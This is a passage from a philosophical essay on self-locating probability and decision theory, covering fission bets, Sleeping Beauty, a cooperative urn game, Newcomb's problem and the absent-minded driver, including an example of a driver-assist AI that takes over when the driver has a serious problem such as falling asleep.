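This can affect how I bet. Suppose I first choose between a bet that pays £10 if I am L and one that pays £6 if I am R, and then between a bet that pays £6 if I am L and one that pays £10 if I am R. If I choose the £6 bet both times, I will get £6 whichever copy I am, but choosing the £10 bets would have guaranteed me £10. No probability of being L justifies both of my choices, since the first is sensible only if that probability is below 3/8 and the second only if it is above 5/8. Adlam can therefore criticise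 me for inconsistency. Gao finds nothing wrong with either choice on its own, so he can criticise me only if he judges the two bets together.

They also disagree about repetition. Gao follows a single "I" through many operations and says that its share of L's need not approach any value. Adlam thinks pure self-locating uncertainty can't be repeated in this way, because if I could identify a woman by her results in earlier rounds and ask which copy she is now, I could describe her without using "I", and the uncertainty would be only superficially self-locating.

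Both views have consequences that many people will refuse to accept. In *Debate With Ape In The Coat About Anthrpics*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog supposes that you will wake every day for four years with no memory of the days before. You get a cake every day except the one leap day, when someone stabs you in the eye. Surely you should think, on waking, that you probably won't be stabbed today, since only one of the 1,461 days is bad. Gao can agree that nearly all the days are safe, but he can't say that today is probably one of them. Adlam, who extends her argument to different times in one person's life, has to allow you to be almost certain that today is the leap day.

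Bentham's Bulldog used the example against another online writer, Ape in the coat, who objected to being misrepresented. In the comments on *The First-Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample*, Ape in the coat accepts 1/2 for being L and rejects only some uses of the random-sample assumption. On this view, if scientists split me into ten people and nine of them will wake in red rooms, I should expect red at odds of nine to one. But if a fair coin decides whether nine of me wake in red rooms or one of me wakes in a blue room, the odds of red to blue are even. I may treat myself as a random member of the copies who exist, which is enough for the fission games, but not of the copies who might have existed.

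### Favouring some copies over others

Someone could reject equal chances and still believe that there is a correct probability of being each copy. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues explore this option in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, in response to a problem in cosmology. Some physical theories predict enormous numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, have a random experience and vanish. If a theory implies that most observers with exactly your evidence are Boltzmann brains, Elga's principle forces you either to reject the theory or to conclude that you are probably hallucinating. You could avoid this choice by giving deceived observers less probability. With a "discount factor" of 0.1, an undeceived observer is ten times as probable as a deceived one in the same world. If we count Dup as deceived, Dr Evil can be about 91 per cent sure that he is not Dup.

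The bias gives odd probabilities for ordinary chance events. Suppose an undeceived person wakes in a green room on Monday and dies that night, and someone then tosses a fair coin. After heads, a deceived person wakes on Tuesday in a white room under green light. After tails, an undeceived person wakes in a room that really is green. If we add the bias to self-sampling, "Monday and heads" has probability 20/44 and "Monday and tails" has probability 11/44. A person who learns that it is Monday must therefore assign heads a probability of 20/31, or about 65 per cent, although nobody has tossed the coin yet.

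Dogramaci and colleagues avoid that result by adding the bias to self-indication, but another problem remains under both rules. Suppose you are standing in front of a wall with your eyes closed. You know it will look red, but there is a tiny chance that trick lighting is responsible. You are deceived only if you open your eyes under trick lighting, so the discount applies only after you look. Looking therefore makes you more confident that the lighting is normal, even though you knew the wall would look red either way. This violates Reflection, the principle that your confidence now should match the confidence you rationally expect to have later.

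Dogramaci and colleagues leave open whether the bias is worth accepting despite these drawbacks. Even if it is, it doesn't help Gao with the fission games. Neither L nor R is more deceived than the other, so a bias against deceived observers still gives each of them 1/2.

### Counting hats and clones

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, defend assigning equal chances when testing cosmological theories. They imagine using a theory to generate a very long list of possible universes. Under their principle of self-locating indifference, an observer should then make predictions as if someone had picked her present moment at random from all the moments in those universes when an observer is in the same state of mind.

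Their principle goes further than Elga's because it also covers cases where the number of observers varies. Half the universes on Beauty's list contain one awakening and half contain two, so heads gets a probability of 1/3. A selfish Beauty who follows the principle values Armstrong's coupon at 2/3 − x and buys it at the same prices as someone who cares about the total. My expected reward is therefore sure to equal the group's average only when the group's size is fixed.

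Azhar and colleagues accept that no process selected me. They think I may still treat myself as a random member of the group, as long as I belong to it and have no reason to believe I am more likely to be one member than another. They say that "we do not know", though an honest answer to most questions, doesn't help someone who has to decide which way to run from a tornado. Gao could reply that a tornado's path depends on a physical process that we can have evidence about.

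They also borrow an example from the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin. Everyone at a conference is wearing a hat but can't see its colour, and 80 per cent of the hats are white. Each person must bet £100 on the colour of her own hat. If they all bet on white, 80 per cent of them will win, compared with about half if they guess at random. Over twenty such conferences, 99.7 per cent of those who always bet on white will finish ahead.

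The hats are a poor test of Gao's view, because he would make the same bet. In his own example, ten people in a dark room receive one white hat and nine black ones, and he gives himself a 10 per cent chance of having the white one. He was already there when someone handed out the hats, and his chance would be the same if the other nine people were mannequins.

Azhar and colleagues have a better test. Scientists put a man to sleep, make five clones of him and destroy the original. Each clone has a creation number from 1 to 5, which is also his room number, and a second number that the scientists assign by a random shuffle. He knows neither number, but he can bet on what each one is, losing $1 if he is wrong and winning $10 if he is right. The scientists then clone all the clones in the same way, and continue for a hundred rounds. If everyone bets on 5 every time, 99.77 per cent of the final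 clones will be ahead on their creation numbers, and exactly the same percentage will be ahead on their shuffled numbers.

Gao can accept betting on the creation numbers if I choose each guess by drawing one of five cards at random. The draw gives me a 1/5 chance of being right whichever clone I am, so the 99.77 per cent is my own chance of finishing ahead, and I have a selfish reason to play. Azhar and colleagues see no important difference between this and betting on 5 every time. Gao does, because if I am number 4 in every round, always betting on 5 will lose every time, and he doesn't regard that history as improbable.

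They challenge anyone who holds this view to name a physical difference between the two kinds of number. Suppose each clone keeps both of his records, labelled only X and Y. Even if all 5¹⁰⁰ clones pooled their records, they couldn't tell which set came from the shuffle. Gao can answer that the difference is in how the numbers arose and what each clone could expect beforehand, so he never predicted a difference in the records. This answer is consistent, but it means that no evidence the clones could collect from their results could support his view.

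### Created in room 53, or sent there

An incubator might create one person in each of a hundred numbered rooms, or it might create a hundred people and then send them to the rooms at random. Gao says that "I am in room 53" has no probability in the first case and a probability of 1 per cent in the second. If I went through the room assignment repeatedly, I would land in room 53 about one time in a hundred. The first case is much harder to repeat with me in it. As *Which Questions Are Anthropic Questions?* points out, an incubator could run ten thousand times and produce a million people, but it would be absurd to say that I was one of the people created each time.

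The critic who devised the $1000 and $999 games tried to close the gap with a chain of five incubators, each supposedly equivalent to the next. The incubators work from "character sheets", which they fill in at random with the data needed to make a person.

| Incubator | What it does | Gao's answer for room 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fills in a sheet and creates that person in room 1, then does the same for each other room | No probability |
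| 2 | Fills in all the sheets first, then creates the people in their rooms in list order | No probability |
| 3 | Shuffles the list of sheets before creating anyone | Depends on what "I" can refer to |
| 4 | Creates the people in a waiting area, shuffles their sheets and sends each person to the matching room | 1 per cent |
| 5 | Creates the people in a waiting area, then lists and shuffles the people themselves | 1 per cent |

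Gao rejects the chain of reasoning at the third incubator. He says that I know I am this person, but that it is unclear whether I can trace myself back to a sheet that existed before I did. On his reading, the incubator could make two people from one sheet, so I can't trace myself back, and the third incubator is like the first. If each sheet could only ever produce one person, he would accept 1 per cent.

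Adlam's distinction draws the line elsewhere. Suppose I learn that I am the only one of the hundred with green eyes. The first incubator fills in its sheets at random, so it was equally likely to put the green-eyed person in any of the rooms. An onlooker would give that person a 1 per cent chance of being in room 53, and I know that I am that person. My uncertainty is therefore superficial, even though the incubator created me where I am. Adlam makes a similar point about two copies whose hair has been dyed different colours. If one of the dyes makes the eyes sting, a copy with sore eyes can ask what colour the sore-eyed copy's hair is, which is an ordinary question about the dyes. Gao would have to say that the onlooker's 1 per cent is not my probability, which is no easier to believe here than it was for the sole survivor of repeated killings.

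The example of green eyes doesn't apply to exact clones, but the distinction Gao draws looks strange for them too. Suppose an incubator builds a hundred identical bodies, none of which wakes until it is in its room. If the incubator builds each body in its room, Gao says I have no selfish reason to prefer a bet that I am not in room 53 to an equally priced bet that I am. If it builds the bodies in the corridor and shuffles the trolleys before wheeling them in, then on Gao's view I should much prefer the first bet, which I have a 99 per cent chance of winning. Yet no one is conscious during the shuffle, and I would wake to the same experience either way.

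### Two machines and a coin

The same critic then asked Gao about a coin toss that changes nothing. An experimenter builds two machines that look alike. One pays $1000 if someone presses "I am L", and the other pays $999 if someone presses "I am not L". He puts the first in front of L and the second in front of R. This is the same as the first of the $1000 and $999 games, so Gao says that no strategy is rational. The experimenter now announces that he will toss a coin and swap the machines if it lands heads. It lands tails, so the machines stay where they are. The critic suspected that, on Gao's theory, the toss would create a reason to press "I am L", and thought this bizarre enough to indicate a flaw in the theory.

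Gao accepted the consequence. He said that once the experimenter has assigned the machines at random, I am equally likely to have either, and "I am L" pays a dollar more. I could check that the odds are equal by playing many times, since each button would pay out in about half the rounds.

His answer is right if I haven't seen the coin. Suppose that over many rounds I am L in a fraction f of them, where f could be anything. When the coin lands tails, I have the $1000 machine whenever I am L, which is a fraction f of the time. When it lands heads, I have it whenever I am R, which is a fraction 1 − f. The share of all rounds in which I have the $1000 machine is therefore about

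½ × f + ½ × (1 − f) = ½

whatever f is. Pressing "I am L" is then worth $500 to me and pressing "I am not L" is worth $499.50. The unseen toss does change something, because my reward no longer depends on which copy I am.

In the critic's story, however, I see the coin land tails. Only the rounds with tails then matter, and in those I have the $1000 machine a fraction f of the time. On Gao's own principles, I am in the same position as when I started. He should have replied that the toss gives me a strategy only until I learn the result.

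That reply would remove the apparent magic, but it has an odd consequence. Before I hear the result of the coin toss, I have a reason to press "I am L", and I lose that reason whether I hear heads or tails. I know this in advance, so I should avoid hearing the result if I want my choice to be rational. This is close to the violation of Reflection that Dogramaci and colleagues found in the biased view. Someone who gives herself an even chance of being L avoids this problem, because the two buttons are worth $500 and $499.50 to her before the toss, after it, and if there is no toss.

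### Choosing a society without knowing one's place

Moral philosophers and economists have argued for decades over the same premise in cases where no one is copied. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proposed judging societies impartially by asking which one a person would choose for herself if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it. She is self-interested, but with equal chances her expected utility is the average utility of the members, so she will choose the society with the highest average.

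In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls denied that people behind his veil of ignorance may assume an equal chance of being anyone, because they know nothing that would support one set of probabilities over another. He thought they shouldn't rely on the principle of indifference for a choice as serious as the basic terms of their lives.

Suppose there are two societies of ten people. In the first, nine people get 10 and one gets 0. In the second, everyone gets 8. These numbers measure utility, so they already reflect any dislike of risk. If q is the chooser's chance of being the person who gets 0, the first society is worth 10(1 − q) to her and the second is worth 8.

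| Chance of being the person with 0 (q) | Value of the first society | Value of the second society |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 8 |
| 1/5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 8 |

Harsanyi's chooser sets q at 1/10 and takes the first society. She would make the same choice for any q below 1/5, so she doesn't need exactly equal chances, but she does need some reason to think q is that low. Rawls's chooser doesn't assign q a value. She compares the worst positions, which are 0 and 8, and takes the second society.

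Neither Rawls nor Gao lets a person who doesn't know who they are assume an equal chance of being anyone in the group, but their reasons differ. Rawls withholds the probabilities as part of a thought experiment about fairness, while Gao thinks that no such probabilities exist in the copying cases. If ten existing people drew lots for their places, Gao would give each of them a 1/10 chance of drawing the 0, and the first society would be worth 9 to each. If a machine instead created ten copies directly in those places, he would say that none of them had a selfish reason to prefer one society over the other, whereas Rawls's chooser would still take the 8.

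Harsanyi later suggested that the equal chances could also express a moral requirement to give everyone's interests the same weight. This protects his conclusion from Rawls's objection, because the chooser no longer needs evidence about who she will be. But it turns the equal chances into equal weights of the kind Adlam describes. A chooser who takes the first society for that reason is being fair to ten people, and she need not expect the 9 for herself.

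## Choosing for myself and choosing a policy for everyone

In the fission games, people disagree about the probability that I am L and about whether I should choose for myself or for the group. A game with coloured balls lets us study the second question without the dispute about probability. It involves no copies, and a real draw decides which ball I get, so Gao accepts that I can use an ordinary probability, even from my own perspective.

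### Twenty people and two urns

An experimenter picks one of two urns at random. One urn holds 18 green balls and 2 red ones, and the other holds 2 green and 18 red. Twenty people each draw a ball without seeing anyone else's. Everyone with a green ball then goes to a separate room and says whether to accept a bet. If all the green-holders accept, the group wins $1 for each green ball and loses $3 for each red one, and the twenty people share the result equally. If even one green-holder refuses, nobody wins or loses anything. The players can agree on a strategy before the draw but can't communicate afterwards.

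If everyone accepts, the group gains 18 − 6 = $12 with the mostly green urn and loses 54 − 2 = $52 with the mostly red one. The urns are equally likely, so a policy of accepting is worth

½ × 12 + ½ × (−52) = −20

and the players should agree to refuse.

Now suppose I draw a green ball. I was nine times as likely to do so from the mostly green urn, so my probability for that urn rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The other green-holders have seen exactly what I have. If I assume that they will answer as I do, accepting seems to be worth

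0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−52) = 5.6

Every green-holder can make the same calculation. If they all act on it, they will abandon the plan and lose $20 per game on average, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Each player receives a twentieth of whatever the group receives, so anything good for the group is good for her, and selfishness isn't the cause of the loss.

A participant in the discussion of Gao's *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* (2024) explained the conflict by following one player through a hundred games. The table shows what the group wins or loses in those games if everyone always accepts.

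| Urn | My ball | Games | Group's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly green | Green | 45 | +$540 |
| Mostly green | Red | 5 | +$60 |
| Mostly red | Green | 5 | −$260 |
| Mostly red | Red | 45 | −$2,340 |

In the fifty games in which I draw green, the group makes $280, or $5.60 a game. In the other fifty it loses $2,280. I have no vote in those games, but other people do, and they reason as I would. Every player sees a profit in her own green games, because eighteen players draw green and count the game when the urn is mostly green, but only two do when it is mostly red.

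### Judging the policy in advance

Ape in the coat recounts the problem's history in *Anthropical paradoxes are paradoxes of probability theory* (2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky devised it in 2009, using copies of you instead of balls. Depending on a digit of pi that you don't know, either 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red ones, or the reverse. Yudkowsky concluded that you shouldn't update on the colour of your room. But a commenter called Psy-Kosh pointed out that the conflict remains if twenty ordinary people draw marbles. If the conflict is a reason to ignore the colour of a room, it is also a reason to ignore the colour of a marble, and few people want to stop learning from such evidence.

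The updateless approach needn't go so far. A strategy chosen in advance can specify one act after a green ball and another after a red one, so the player still responds to what she sees, but she doesn't recalculate the strategy's value afterwards. Before the draw, "accept if you hold green" was worth −$20 and "refuse" was worth nothing, so she refuses. *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* (Neal, 2023) describes Yudkowsky's remedy as choosing as if she controlled every decision process similar to her own.

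Another way to recover the plan is to keep the 0.9 but divide the responsibility. In *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, which discusses a version with ten people, one participant suggests that if nine people must all agree, each of their decisions is a ninth as important as the decision of someone who chooses alone. Applied to the urns, this makes me responsible for an eighteenth of the $12 or for half of the $52 loss:

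0.9 × 12/18 + 0.1 × (−52)/2 = −2

So I should refuse. The method works because dividing by the number of green-holders exactly cancels the effect of my green ball on the probabilities. But the division doesn't describe what I cause, because if the other seventeen accept and I refuse, I cost the group the whole $12.

### What one green-holder can change

Neal keeps both the 0.9 and the usual practice of acting on one's current probabilities. He rejects the premise that all the green-holders will choose alike. One person can make sure that the bet doesn't go ahead, but she can't make sure that it does, since it needs everyone's consent. Suppose each of the others would accept with probability p, independently. There are seventeen other green-holders if the urn is mostly green and only one if it is mostly red. My accepting is therefore worth

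0.9 × 12 × p¹⁷ − 0.1 × 52 × p = 10.8p¹⁷ − 5.2p

to the group, compared with nothing if I refuse.

| Chance that each other green-holder accepts (p) | Value of my accepting |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | −$2.60 |
| 0.9 | −$2.88 |
| 0.95 | −$0.42 |
| 0.99 | +$3.96 |
| 1 | +$5.60 |

The value is positive only when p is above about 0.955. If the players have agreed to refuse, I should expect p to be close to zero, so I have no reason to break the agreement. The $5.60 is correct only if I am certain that everyone else will accept.

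I can be 90 per cent sure that the urn is mostly green and still have reason to refuse a bet that would be good at those odds, because my answer matters only if all the other green-holders accept. That is much more likely when there is only one other green-holder. If p is 0.9, the probability that the urn is mostly green, given that my answer matters, is about 62 per cent, which is below the roughly 81 per cent the bet needs to break even.

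Jurors face a similar problem, because a juror's vote matters only when the other votes leave the verdict open. *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2009) studies a related puzzle in which it seems that someone could sell three rational players a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. In *The puzzle of the hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that nobody could, and that the odds at which a person should bet can differ from her confidence. They compare this to strategic voting, since people don't always serve the common interest by reporting how things seem to them.

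One of Neal's readers objected that a green-holder should refuse even if she expects everyone else to accept, because if the players were raising money for a charity, it would lose money on average when they all accepted. Neal calculated the charity's average loss when nineteen players always accept and only the last player's policy can vary. The charity loses $22.80 a game if she always refuses and $20 if she always accepts. Accepting is better because her refusal matters only when she holds green, and in nine out of ten of those games it blocks a gain. The reader conceded the point.

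These figures also show that updating doesn't cause the conflict by itself. Before the draw, this one player's group can expect to gain $2.80 more per game if she accepts than if she refuses. After she draws a green ball, which happens in half of the games, the expected gain is $5.60. The two calculations agree because her policy makes no difference in the games where she draws red, so ignoring those games doesn't change which choice is better. But if she is choosing for everyone, her choice also affects the games in which she holds red and others hold green. Updating removes those games from the calculation, and most of the losses occur in them.

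Neal's solution depends on what the players expect of one another. Nobody gains by accepting if they all expect refusal, or by refusing if they all expect acceptance. Gao's comment on Neal's post criticises this dependence, because the calculation doesn't determine which expectation is correct. The players' agreement before the draw is a good reason to expect refusal, but it doesn't follow from the odds.

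Ape in the coat complained that Neal had solved a more convenient problem, and asked what would happen if one acceptance were enough to commit the whole group to the bet. A participant replied that each green-holder should then accept occasionally, because at least one acceptance is more likely among eighteen green-holders than among two. If each accepts about 4.5 per cent of the time, the group gains about $1.09 a game on average, so always refusing is no longer the best plan.

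Neal found the same pattern when he kept the unanimity rule but reversed the payments, so that the group wins $3 for each red ball and loses $1 for each green one. The group gains $20 on average if everyone always accepts, but $21.09 if each green-holder accepts with a probability of about 0.955. A green-holder who trusts the others to follow this plan expects the same payoff whether she accepts or declines. Her own calculation therefore gives her no reason to depart from the plan, but no reason to follow it either, which Neal finds "somewhat disappointing".

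Twenty strangers can behave differently and randomise separately, but exact copies in identical rooms can do so only if something random differs between the rooms. Neal regards cases involving exact copies as too unrealistic for us to learn anything from them about actual people. That is a reasonable reply to a problem about balls, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's original version. A person who knows that her copies will match her has to decide whether that knowledge should affect her choice, and Neal's formula can't settle this because it treats the others' answers as independent of hers.

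### Two probabilities for one urn

In *Anthropical paradoxes are paradoxes of probability theory*, Ape in the coat accepts that the players' choices are linked and tries to remove the conflict by distinguishing two events. "I" am a person who might have drawn either colour, so drawing green is evidence about the urn and raises my probability that it is the mostly green one to 0.9. A "Decider" is by definition someone who holds a green ball. There is always a Decider, so learning that one exists leaves the probability at 0.5. The group bet depends on what the Deciders say, whoever they are, so Ape in the coat uses 0.5 for it.

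Ape in the coat adds a personal bet to show that both figures are needed. Each player guesses which urn the experimenter chose, and wins $10 if she is right or loses $10 if she is wrong. A player with a green ball should guess the mostly green urn, for an expected gain of 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8, but should still refuse the group bet. Ape in the coat says that anyone who used the same probability for both bets would do worse.

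But a player can evaluate both bets with a single set of probabilities. Before the draw, she can compare complete policies using the even odds of the two urns. "Guess the urn that matches my ball" is right 90 per cent of the time and worth $8, while "everyone accepts the group bet" is worth −$20. Neal's player, who uses a probability of 0.9, can also do well on both bets, as long as she expects the others to refuse.

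Gao agrees that 0.5 and 0.9 are both legitimate but objects that Ape in the coat works backwards from the bets on offer to a probability. He asks what I should do if I hold a green ball and learn that everyone else has accepted. Ape in the coat answers that I am now the only decider, so I should use 0.9 and accept. Gao replies that the others also decided and that their answers count as much as mine.

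His objection is a good one. Learning that the others will accept whenever they hold a green ball changes what my answer can bring about, but gives me no new evidence about the urn. Ape in the coat can rightly say that both mathematical models were available before anyone offered a bet. But I know that I in particular hold a green ball, which already implies that someone does. The figure of 0.5 leaves out part of what I know, so using it has to be justified by the choice, not the evidence.

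### A personal decision and a coordination strategy

Gao justifies this by arguing that the players face two decisions. A coordination strategy prescribes what everyone should do and aims at the largest combined payoff. The players work it out from the outside view, which has no "I" in it, so my green ball appears there only as the fact that some participant holds green. They all knew that already, so the probability stays at 0.5. A personal strategy concerns only my own act and my own payoff. I work it out from my own perspective, using a probability of 0.9 and treating the others' actions as part of my surroundings.

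According to Gao, the paradox arises when someone uses the 0.9 from the personal decision to evaluate a strategy for everybody. The assumption that all green-holders will act alike makes this switch hard to notice. Gao says that predicting what everyone will do is different from prescribing it, since "the pre-game plan is not my decision." He doesn't say that the assumption itself is false.

The equal shares also make the switch harder to see, so Gao changes the rules so that only the red-holders divide the gains and losses. Before the draw, each player still expects to lose $1 a game if everyone accepts, so the group should still agree to refuse. But once I hold a green ball, I will neither gain nor lose anything, whatever I say. I can answer as I like if I care only about my own payoff in this game, but I must refuse if I am committed to the group's plan.

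Neal doubted that the first-person perspective explains the two probabilities. He imagined an onlooker with a description that fits exactly one participant. The onlooker asks whether that person drew a green ball and learns that she did. The onlooker too should now give the mostly green urn a probability of 0.9, and should impose the bet on the group if he can.

Such an onlooker would gain the group an average of $5.60 each time he stepped in, or $2.80 a game averaged over all games. The players can't copy him, because he stays out of every game in which the barefoot woman draws red, and in those games other people hold green balls and would each accept on their own account. Gao replied that Neal's question came from a theory of evidence that Gao rejects. But the example shows that anyone who follows one particular person through the draw can reach 0.9, whether or not that person is "I".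 Gao's distinction between the two decisions is sound, but it doesn't depend on the primitive self.

Another objection is that people who follow their personal strategies can all end up worse off. Suppose each green-holder accepts because she expects the others to accept. Their expectations are correct and each has made her best reply, yet they lose an average of $1 each per game when they could have lost nothing. One of Gao's commenters argued that using 0.9 can't be in my own interest, because when I draw red I pay for the decisions of people who drew green and reasoned as I do.

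Gao answers that I don't control those people. If everyone else always accepts, I lose an average of $1.14 a game if I always refuse and $1 if I always accept, so accepting is better for me even though the result is bad. He sees this as an ordinary failure to cooperate. Bovens and Rabinowicz likewise compare their puzzle to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture by each doing what is best for themselves.

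With equal shares, the urn game is easier to manage than a shared pasture. A herder gains by adding an animal even if the others hold back, but a green-holder gains nothing by accepting if the others refuse. Selfish people can therefore keep an agreement to refuse if they trust each other to keep it. The agreement is more fragile when only the red-holders pay, because a selfish green-holder loses nothing by breaking it.

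### What the contrast explains about fission

In *Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT*, Gao calls arguments from the group's success acausal, because they treat my guess as a stand-in for guesses I don't cause. In the urn game, my probability for the urn is 0.9 throughout, but what I should do depends on whether I judge only my own act or everyone's. If this difference also explained why I have no selfish strategy after fission, switching to linked choice should give me one.

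In the first of the $1000 and $999 games, let q be my probability of being L. My reward depends on who I am and what I say, but not on what the other copy says.

| My answer | Other copy's answer | My reward if I am L | My reward if I am R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am L" | The same | $1000 | $0 |
| "I am L" | Different | $1000 | $0 |
| "I am not L" | The same | $0 | $999 |
| "I am not L" | Different | $0 | $999 |

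Under causal evaluation, I hold the other copy's answer fixed. Saying "I am L" is then worth $1000q to me and denying it is worth $999(1 − q), whichever answer she gives. Under linked evaluation, I consider only the rows in which we answer alike, and the values are the same. Under both methods, I should say "I am L" if q is above 999/1999, just under a half. My answer can't help me estimate q either, because if we answer alike, I give the same answer whether I am L or R.

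If q is 1/2, a causal theorist has a purely selfish reason to say "I am L". If q has no value, neither causal nor linked evaluation can rank the two answers. Armstrong's linked choices give an answer without q only when I also care about the other copy's winnings. Gao is therefore right to criticise people who cite the group's winnings as evidence about mine, but only his claim that "I am L" has no probability can explain why I lack a strategy of my own.

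The two methods do give different answers when each copy's act affects the other's reward. A comment below *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* describes a dilemma in which Jimmy can take one piece of chocolate or give Jenny three, and Jenny has the same choice. Suppose L and R face this dilemma instead. If each woman considers only what her own act causes, she should take the one piece, because she will have one more than if she had given, whatever the other does. If their choices are linked, each should give, because she will then receive three pieces instead of one. Neither woman needs to know whether she is L, or how likely that is. Gao can recommend a selfish strategy here, which is to take the chocolate.

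### Leaving the decider out of the model

Gao prefers causal evaluation because of his account of what a decision is. He thinks the model of the world used in making a decision should leave out the person deciding, which critics of causal decision theory consider a flaw in the theory. In his view, any account of the world describes what some person or thing encounters from its own perspective, so that person or thing isn't part of the description.

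Gao illustrates this with a Plinko board, on which a ball bounces down between pegs into one of several slots. Someone who studies the board may predict where the ball will land, but it would be absurd to say that the board decides. He thinks the same is true of a brain that someone else is analysing. He considers "decision" a first-person concept that doesn't apply to anything viewed purely as an object of prediction.

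Gao uses this account to answer Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box holds a thousand dollars. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because your choice can't change what is inside them, yet people who take only the closed box usually leave much richer. He replies that if we analyse you as a predictable system, you have nothing to decide. If you are deciding, you must treat your choice as unpredictable and the predictor's accuracy as a statistic. For example, the predictor could be right 90 per cent of the time because 90 per cent of people take one box and it always guesses that they will. In that case you should take both.

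That predictor, however, makes the same guess about everyone, while the usual one distinguishes people who will take one box from people who will take both, so Gao has replaced the hard case with an easier one. A choice also probably doesn't stop being a decision when someone can predict it. Even if a woman knows that her brother will turn down a bribe, he still decides to turn it down.

In another problem, Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds you stranded in a desert and will take you to town only if he expects you to pay him on arrival. In a comment on *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, being left behind is worth 0, a free ride 10 and a paid ride 9. Gao says that when the driver asks whether you will pay, you are predicting what you will do, not deciding it. Under causal decision theory, you should not pay once you are in town, and Gao thinks this is rational. But if the driver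 can foresee that you won't pay, he will leave you in the desert with 0, while someone who was going to pay would have got 9.

Gao's solution is precommitment. If you can bind yourself before the driver makes his forecast, the decision is whether to do so, and causal decision theory recommends it because it causes the driver to take you. This helps only people who have a way to bind themselves. Gao admits he finds it hard to make his theory look convincing, and in a note to his post on the urns he calls this approach to Newcomb's problem "not very satisfying". The fission games don't depend on this approach, since nobody there predicts my answer before setting the payments. Someone who rejects Gao's whole account of decisions still needs a value for q to tell me which answer would pay me more on average.

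## Whether beliefs about where I am help me choose

Gao thinks nobody needs a number like q. In the comments below *Why am I Me?*, he said that self-locating probabilities lead to paradoxes and have no practical value for decisions. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer replied that they "can certainly be useful in decision making" and cited a paper he had written with Caspar Oesterheld. Gao took an example from that paper.

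*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a car with a human driver and an AI that takes over when it detects a serious problem, such as the driver falling asleep. The car keeps no record of these incidents, perhaps to spare the driver embarrassment or higher insurance rates, so the AI can't tell whether it has taken over before. Half of all drivers are good and will have one serious problem while they own the car, and the other half are bad and will have two. When the AI takes over, how confident should it be that the driver is good?

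This is Sleeping Beauty with a good driver in place of heads, so halfers answer 1/2 and thirders answer 1/3. Conitzer and Oesterheld ask only for the probability. They mention it may affect when the AI should hand back control, but they don't specify any payoffs.

Gao replied as if they had. In his view, people judge a strategy in this example by the overall reward it brings across all drivers, and halfers and thirders differ over whether to count a bad driver's two incidents once or twice. Once that is decided, the proportions of good and bad drivers determine the answer, and nobody has to adopt the AI's perspective in a particular incident. He granted that a self-locating probability would be useful for maximising the reward of that one instance, but wrote that "no rational strategy exists for this goal".

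We can test this by adding payoffs. Suppose that handing back control at once is worth v to a good driver and −2 per incident to a bad driver, while keeping control is worth 0. If the AI always hands back control, the driver's expected total is ½v − ½ × 4. The table compares this with four ways of evaluating the choice during an incident.

| Evaluation of handing back control | v = 3 | v = 5 |
|---|---|---|
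| Driver's expected total | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Thirder, counting this incident only | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Halfer, counting every incident | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Halfer, counting this incident only | +0.50 | +1.50 |
| Thirder, counting every incident | −1.67 | −1.00 |

Someone who counts only this incident is evaluating causally, while someone who counts every incident is following evidential decision theory, which ranks an act by what one should expect given that one does it. Handing back control now is very good evidence that the AI does the same in the other incident, if there is one. Only the causal thirder and the evidential halfer, who also agreed about Armstrong's bet on tails, match the driver's expected total in both columns. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that, to a first approximation, these are the two combinations that lead to good decisions.

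The expected total is one driver's own, and we can calculate it from an even chance that this driver is good, without adding up anyone else's rewards. Gao was therefore wrong to say that the standard has to cover all drivers. But the example doesn't show that anyone needs a self-locating probability. Whether the driver is good is a fact about the world, and Gao, as a halfer, gives it a probability of 1/2. If the AI cared only about the present incident and v were 3, Gao could tell it to hand back control for an expected gain of 0.50. A harder test for him is a case in which the payoff depends on which incident this is.

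### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes such a case. A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the motorway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

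If he can't randomise, he will do the same thing at both junctions and never get home. His best plan is to keep going and sleep at the motel. But when he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He knew he would reach a junction and his preferences haven't changed, yet he now wants to abandon his plan. If he then realises that he would also have left at the first junction, he must conclude that he is at the first junction and should keep going after all.

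He can do better by randomising. Let p be the probability that he continues at each junction. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice. The plan is therefore worth

V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, and it is worth 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each junction would be worth 5/4.

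Now he is at a junction and doesn't know which. In nine typical trips under the best plan, he reaches the first junction nine times and the second six times. If he matches his beliefs to these frequencies, he gives the first junction a probability of 9/15, or 3/5, and the second 2/5. Leaving is then worth

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

To evaluate continuing, he assumes that he will follow the plan if he comes to another junction. Continuing at the first junction is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2, and continuing at the second is worth 1. So continuing now is worth

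3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

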